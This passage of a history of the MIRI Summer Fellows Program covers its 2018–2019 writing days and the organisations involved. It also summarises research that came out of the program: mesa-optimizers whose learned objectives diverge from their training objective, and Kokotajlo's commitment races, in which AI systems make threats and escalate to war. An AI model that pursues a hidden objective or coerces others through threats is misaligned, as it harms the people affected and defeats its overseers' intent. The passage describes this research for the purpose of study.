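Demski was on MIRI's research staff, as was Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Bayesian Probability is for things that are Space-like Separated from You*. Garrabrant's post has a score of 87 and Demski's has 58, the two highest in the collection. A typical post has about 15.

MIRI's interns wrote at least five more. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley (CHAI, 2018) listed Linsefors, Alex Mennen and Evan Hubinger among MIRI's participants at an August workshop for interns from both groups. Linsefors wrote three posts in the collection, and Mennen and Hubinger wrote one each. That leaves at most 21 posts by people who were not already working for MIRI. The number could be lower, because some of the many pseudonymous authors may also have worked there.

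The writing day looks better as an exercise. Excluding Demski and Garrabrant, 22 accounts published at least one post. That is between 60% and 75% of the group, which numbered 30 if that figure includes the interns and 36 if they are counted separately. The previous year had produced about two posts in total. The 2018 posts were also public at a time when MIRI was keeping most of its new research private.

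In its August newsletter, MIRI called the program "very successful" and highlighted four pieces of writing, counting a post and its follow-up as one. One was by Demski and another by Hubinger, so at least half came from MIRI's own staff and interns.

### *Risks from Learned Optimization*

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* is the clearest case of a collaboration that began at the program. Hubinger, van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Skalse and Garrabrant wrote the paper, which MIRI announced almost a year after the program, in June 2019 (*New paper*, 2019).

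Hubinger described the paper's origin in a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. He had attended the fellows program while at MIRI for a programming internship. People were discussing what they then called "optimization daemons", and he and some other attendees studied the problem and wrote the paper. He didn't give the year, but it must have been 2018, when he was an intern and Mikulik, Skalse and Garrabrant all posted on the writing day.

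Training in machine learning searches through a huge number of possible models for one that performs well on the training examples. The model it finds may itself carry out a search. For example, a model that has learned to solve mazes might plan a route through the whole maze instead of following rules about when to turn left or right. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer. It has its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. If every training maze happened to have the same object at the exit, the model's objective might be to reach that object, and it would then go to the wrong place in a maze where the object was somewhere else. Inner alignment is the problem of making the model's own objective match the training objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that would be good to pursue.

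This supports MIRI's claim that the program started collaborations, including between participants and staff. MIRI described van Merwijk, Mikulik and Skalse as external collaborators, so three outsiders wrote the paper with an intern and a staff researcher. The paper is weaker evidence about recruitment, because Hubinger was already at MIRI when he attended. But it gave him the chance to work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, where he interned before returning to MIRI as a researcher.

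At the start of 2018, Garrabrant had predicted how much public progress MIRI would make in each of its research areas. He predicted "weak-to-modest" progress in subsystem alignment, the area that covers the paper's subject, and later judged that MIRI had achieved it, largely because of this paper. MIRI fell short of his predictions in decision theory and two other areas. However, he was rating his own paper, and work on it had continued long after the program ended.

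## The 2019 program, its writing day and what followed

In March 2019, MIRI announced that it and CFAR would run the program again from August 9 to 24, under its original name. It took place at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. Food and lodging were free, but participants had to stay on site and could not have big deadlines right afterwards.

Admissions went faster than the year before. Applications closed on March 31, the organizers interviewed finalists from April 1 to 17, and applicants heard back in April, more than three months before the program started. According to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019), 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers took part, about as many as in 2018. CFAR gave the length as 14 days, presumably leaving out the days of arrival and departure.

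### What the organizers wanted to teach

On its page *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019*, CFAR again promised to boost participants in four skills. Its own rationality techniques still came first, but forecasting was no longer a separate skill, and the organizers no longer promised technical crash courses. Participants would learn "deconfusion" and the main disagreements among leading alignment researchers. They would also practice "generative research skill", which included sharing their progress through talks, papers and models.

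Deconfusion was MIRI's word for the purpose of its research. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described it as getting to the point where one can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. By 20, he had learned concepts that mathematicians had worked out, and this no longer confused him. He thought that researchers, himself included, were still confused about what it means to "aim" a powerful AI system at a task.

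In the program, deconfusion meant noticing gaps in an argument and asking "why do we think we know what we think we know?", particularly about predictions of how AI will develop. The program may therefore have kept some of its forecasting material under the heading of deconfusion.

The organizers were looking especially for people interested in embedded agency, which is reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. A chess program is not embedded in this sense. It reasons about a board, it is not on the board, and no move can damage or change it. An AI system that reasons about the real world runs on a computer in that world. Soares lists four features of such an agent:

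- There is no sharp boundary between the agent and its environment.
- The agent is smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a complete model of it.
- It has to reason about itself. If it can predict its own decision, it is no longer clear what it means to ask what would happen if it decided otherwise.
- Its parts may work against each other, as when a trained model pursues an objective that its training did not intend.

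Much of the material from the 2018 crash courses fits under these headings. Logical uncertainty, for example, matters to an agent too small to compute every consequence of what it knows. The mathematics probably changed less than the new list of skills suggests.

According to CFAR's newsletter, fellows tried research directly during the two weeks, and practiced double crux and blogging as a way to develop their ideas. They also spent some of the time following their own interests and confusions. Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch visited to talk about their research agendas.

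### The workshops for computer scientists

By 2019 the fellows program was no longer MIRI's main way to find researchers. MIRI and CFAR had held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshop in February 2018, according to Timelines Wiki. Like the fellows program, AIRCS was free and combined rationality training with material on alignment. But its workshops lasted only about five days and took place about every two months, and their technical content leaned toward computer science instead of mathematics.

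MIRI (2019) counted eight 4.5-day AIRCS workshops that year, 36 days in total, and planned ten workshops for 2020. CFAR (2019) reported that AIRCS had taken up roughly a third of its staff time since 2018. AIRCS and the fellows program together made up about half of CFAR's workshop output, which leaves roughly a sixth for the fellows program if AIRCS's share of output matched its share of staff time.

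MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates by December 2019. CFAR counted 12 graduates who had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research, including three who had since left those positions. It judged that AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of the 12 cases, but admitted that neither its staff nor its participants were good at predicting what would have happened otherwise. Neither organization published a similar count for the fellows program. MIRI wrote only that the program played "a similar role" for it but was "more targeted at mathematicians".

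That specialty had become less useful. Soares explained in his 2018 update that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with the help of an unusual kind of mathematician. Its newer projects involved building software to test ideas, and good engineers from many backgrounds could help with them.

### The second writing day

On August 22, the fourteenth day of the program, the organizers again gave everyone the day to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum. Pace (2019) lists 32 posts besides his own announcement in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*. A week later, he put the total at 34 in *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup 1* (2019). There he began re-posting them a few at a time so that people had a proper chance to read and comment on them. Readers in 2018 had complained about getting everything at once.

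MIRI's staff and interns wrote a smaller share of the posts in 2019 than in 2018. In its September newsletter, MIRI credited them with four of the 32 posts: two by Scott Garrabrant, one by Abram Demski and one by Matthew Graves. In 2018, MIRI's researchers and interns had written at least seven of 28. Of the other 2019 posts, Pace wrote one, a question about why human intelligence varies so much, and the remaining 27 came from 20 accounts. If all 20 belonged to fellows, about two thirds of the fellows published something, about the same share as in 2018.

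The two highest-scoring posts, at 165 and 122, are by Daniel Kokotajlo, who was not on MIRI's staff. The year before, the top two were by Demski and Garrabrant. Outsiders wrote some of the posts that readers valued most, though scores change as people vote and a popular post is not necessarily a good one.

MIRI called the program "very successful", as it had in 2018. It highlighted one post by Adele Lopez, one by Evan Hubinger and two each by Kokotajlo and John Wentworth. MIRI hired Hubinger, a former intern, as a researcher later in 2019.

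Some of the posts were first steps in longer projects. Donald Hobson, for instance, wanted to handle logical counterfactuals, which are questions about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. He first treated logical statements as points in a graph and connected those that are provably equivalent, so that finding a proof is like finding a path through an infinite maze. When a reader asked whether this picture was standard, he replied that it was not and that the part on counterfactuals was still unfinished.

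### Every logical inductor is a market

Wentworth's short paper *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019) builds on MIRI's earlier work. Garrabrant and his colleagues had constructed one logical inductor, a system whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, by simulating a market in which every efficient trader takes part. Wentworth proved that every logical inductor can be represented as a market of this kind.

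The proof starts with one trader, T, and a series of prices that T cannot exploit. At each step T looks at the prices and decides what to hold. Wentworth adds a second trader, M, who always takes the opposite position. If T buys ten shares in a claim at 40 cents, M sells ten shares at 40 cents. Their holdings add up to zero, so the market clears at the original prices.

This would work for any prices, even foolish ones, if M had an unlimited budget, but the traders' budgets are limited. M loses whatever T wins, so if T could make unlimited profits, M would eventually go broke and could no longer take the other side. But T cannot exploit these prices, so its winnings are limited, and so are M's losses. M only needs a starting budget above that limit. The same argument works for all efficient traders together, as long as their combined budget is finite.

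The theorem resembles the one in Demski's 2018 post, and Wentworth himself compared it to a theorem about expected utility. It has a similar limit too. There has to be some market that would produce the same prices as a logical inductor, but the inductor doesn't have to contain a simulated market.

One commenter pointed out that Wentworth's market differs from the original one, which had no trader on the other side. The commenter did not think this invalidated the result. The opposite of an efficient trading strategy is also efficient, so a market with every efficient trader already contains a trader to take the other side.

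Wentworth concluded more broadly that researchers should often model an agent as a market of "subagents" instead of giving it a single utility function. The theorem doesn't establish this because it covers only logical inductors. He kept working on the question of which structures an agent must have. Later posts that link to the result include *Selection Theorems* (2021), which describes a research program on that question, and *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024).

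### Commitment races

The most widely discussed post of the day was Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), which is about bargaining. It considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and do not care how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and will themselves give in to a credible threat.

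In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. So each driver wants to commit first, but if both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning about the other's commitment, including by working out what the other is going to do, even if it acts later in time. Thinking longer can therefore be a disadvantage. Both agents would do better if they learned about the world and each other before committing, but each has an incentive to commit while it still knows little.

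Kokotajlo's example is two AI systems that each decide early on to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One treats a demand as unfair if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could have gained.

Suppose, for example, that the second system can gain 100 as long as the first gains no more than 50, and that the second loses two points for every further point the first gains. The Nash solution gives them 50 and 100. Each could get at most 100, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 each. If the first insists on 67 and the second on 100, no agreement satisfies both. In Kokotajlo's story, the systems meet years later and end up in all-out war, although each only meant to resist unfair demands.

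Kokotajlo answered the objection that any system clever enough to be dangerous would see this coming by arguing that the pressure to commit early acts before the system has had time to become wise. He also thought AI systems would be able to make commitments more easily than people, because they might be able to bind themselves by changing their own code. He wrote that he was "not certain that this is a big problem".

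Part of the idea came from MIRI. Demski had moved away from the institute's traditional approach to decision theory around December 2018. In MIRI's fundraising post, he said he had talked to Kokotajlo about this and that Kokotajlo's post "captures a good chunk of it". Kokotajlo thanked Demski, Wentworth and Romeo Stevens, who all published on the writing day too, and Wei Dai, who had described a version of the problem earlier. A conversation with a staff researcher had led to a public post that other people could build on, as the organizers had hoped.

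By September 2020, Kokotajlo considered commitment races one of the most important things to think about. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict involving AI systems, lists Kokotajlo's post among its research and linked to it in a research agenda as recently as April 2026. One proposed remedy is a mandatory delay before a commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. But the delay could start a new race over the decisions made at its end.

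*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) gave a more optimistic answer ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). It argued that an agent can escape pressure from another simply by not simulating it until after committing. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. That left a more modest claim, that the proposed method could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. The problem still seems to be open.

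### Publishing at an institute that mostly did not publish

The writing day seems odd given MIRI's policy on publishing research. In November 2018, Soares announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) carried this news alongside a public series on embedded agency by Garrabrant and Demski.

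One of Soares's reasons was that better ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of an idea that makes results more trustworthy but no faster. It calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. If MIRI's insights were like that, he thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory, which can't classify a picture by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. Soares couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would have.

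His more practical reason was that researchers who had to worry about whether an idea was safe to share tended to avoid having it. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

The first drawback Soares listed was that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to attract and evaluate new researchers. The fellows program could partly make up for this, because outsiders could work with MIRI's staff for two weeks and MIRI could see how they thought without releasing its private results. As Soares worded it, the policy covered results discovered within MIRI, so it did not apply to ideas that fellows brought with them. MIRI included the "many interesting outputs" of the writing day when it told donors about its public writing in 2019.

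But this also makes the posts a poor guide to MIRI's main work at the time. A fellow who enjoyed two weeks studying embedded agency still could not judge much of the research they might be joining.

### Why there was no sixth program

In December 2019, MIRI said it was "considering running MSFP in a shorter format in 2020." CFAR expected to offer a similar mix of workshops to the year before, but it had fewer staff than in 2017 and 2018 and only about 12 months of funding in hand. Its staff were also tired, and five of the 13 long-term employees who had left by then gave burnout as a substantial reason. In February 2020, according to Timelines Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR an "exit grant" of $375,000, enough for about another year.

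At the beginning of March 2020, CFAR responded to the pandemic by cancelling all in-person workshops for the rest of the year, including one due to start within a week, according to its *December Newsletter* (2020). In June, a reply in *How is it going with CFAR?* (2020) said that CFAR was on sabbatical and considering online workshops or mentoring. Neither MIRI nor CFAR seems to have announced a 2020 fellows program, so there was probably no specific program to cancel.

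The pandemic is enough to explain why the program didn't run in 2020, but its absence in later years is better explained by setbacks in MIRI's research. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Some staff were leaving, and MIRI's leaders were looking for a new direction but were pessimistic about most of the alternatives. It would have been hard to recruit people into a research program under those conditions. MIRI had also moved much of its work out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where groups of researchers lived and worked together. It noted that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, and wanted to make its everyday workplace more like a retreat.

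MIRI later gave up on technical research as its main strategy. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI turned to policy and public communication, although Soares had said in 2018 that it could do more good elsewhere. In 2025, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. CFAR took applications for workshops in Prague in 2022 and began piloting its general workshops again in late 2025. Neither organization appears to have revived the fellows program.

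Several people who wrote posts in August 2019 stayed in the field. Hubinger worked at MIRI for some years and then moved to Anthropic, where he leads alignment research. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Both were already writing about AI risk before the 2019 program, and neither seems to have publicly credited the program for his later career.
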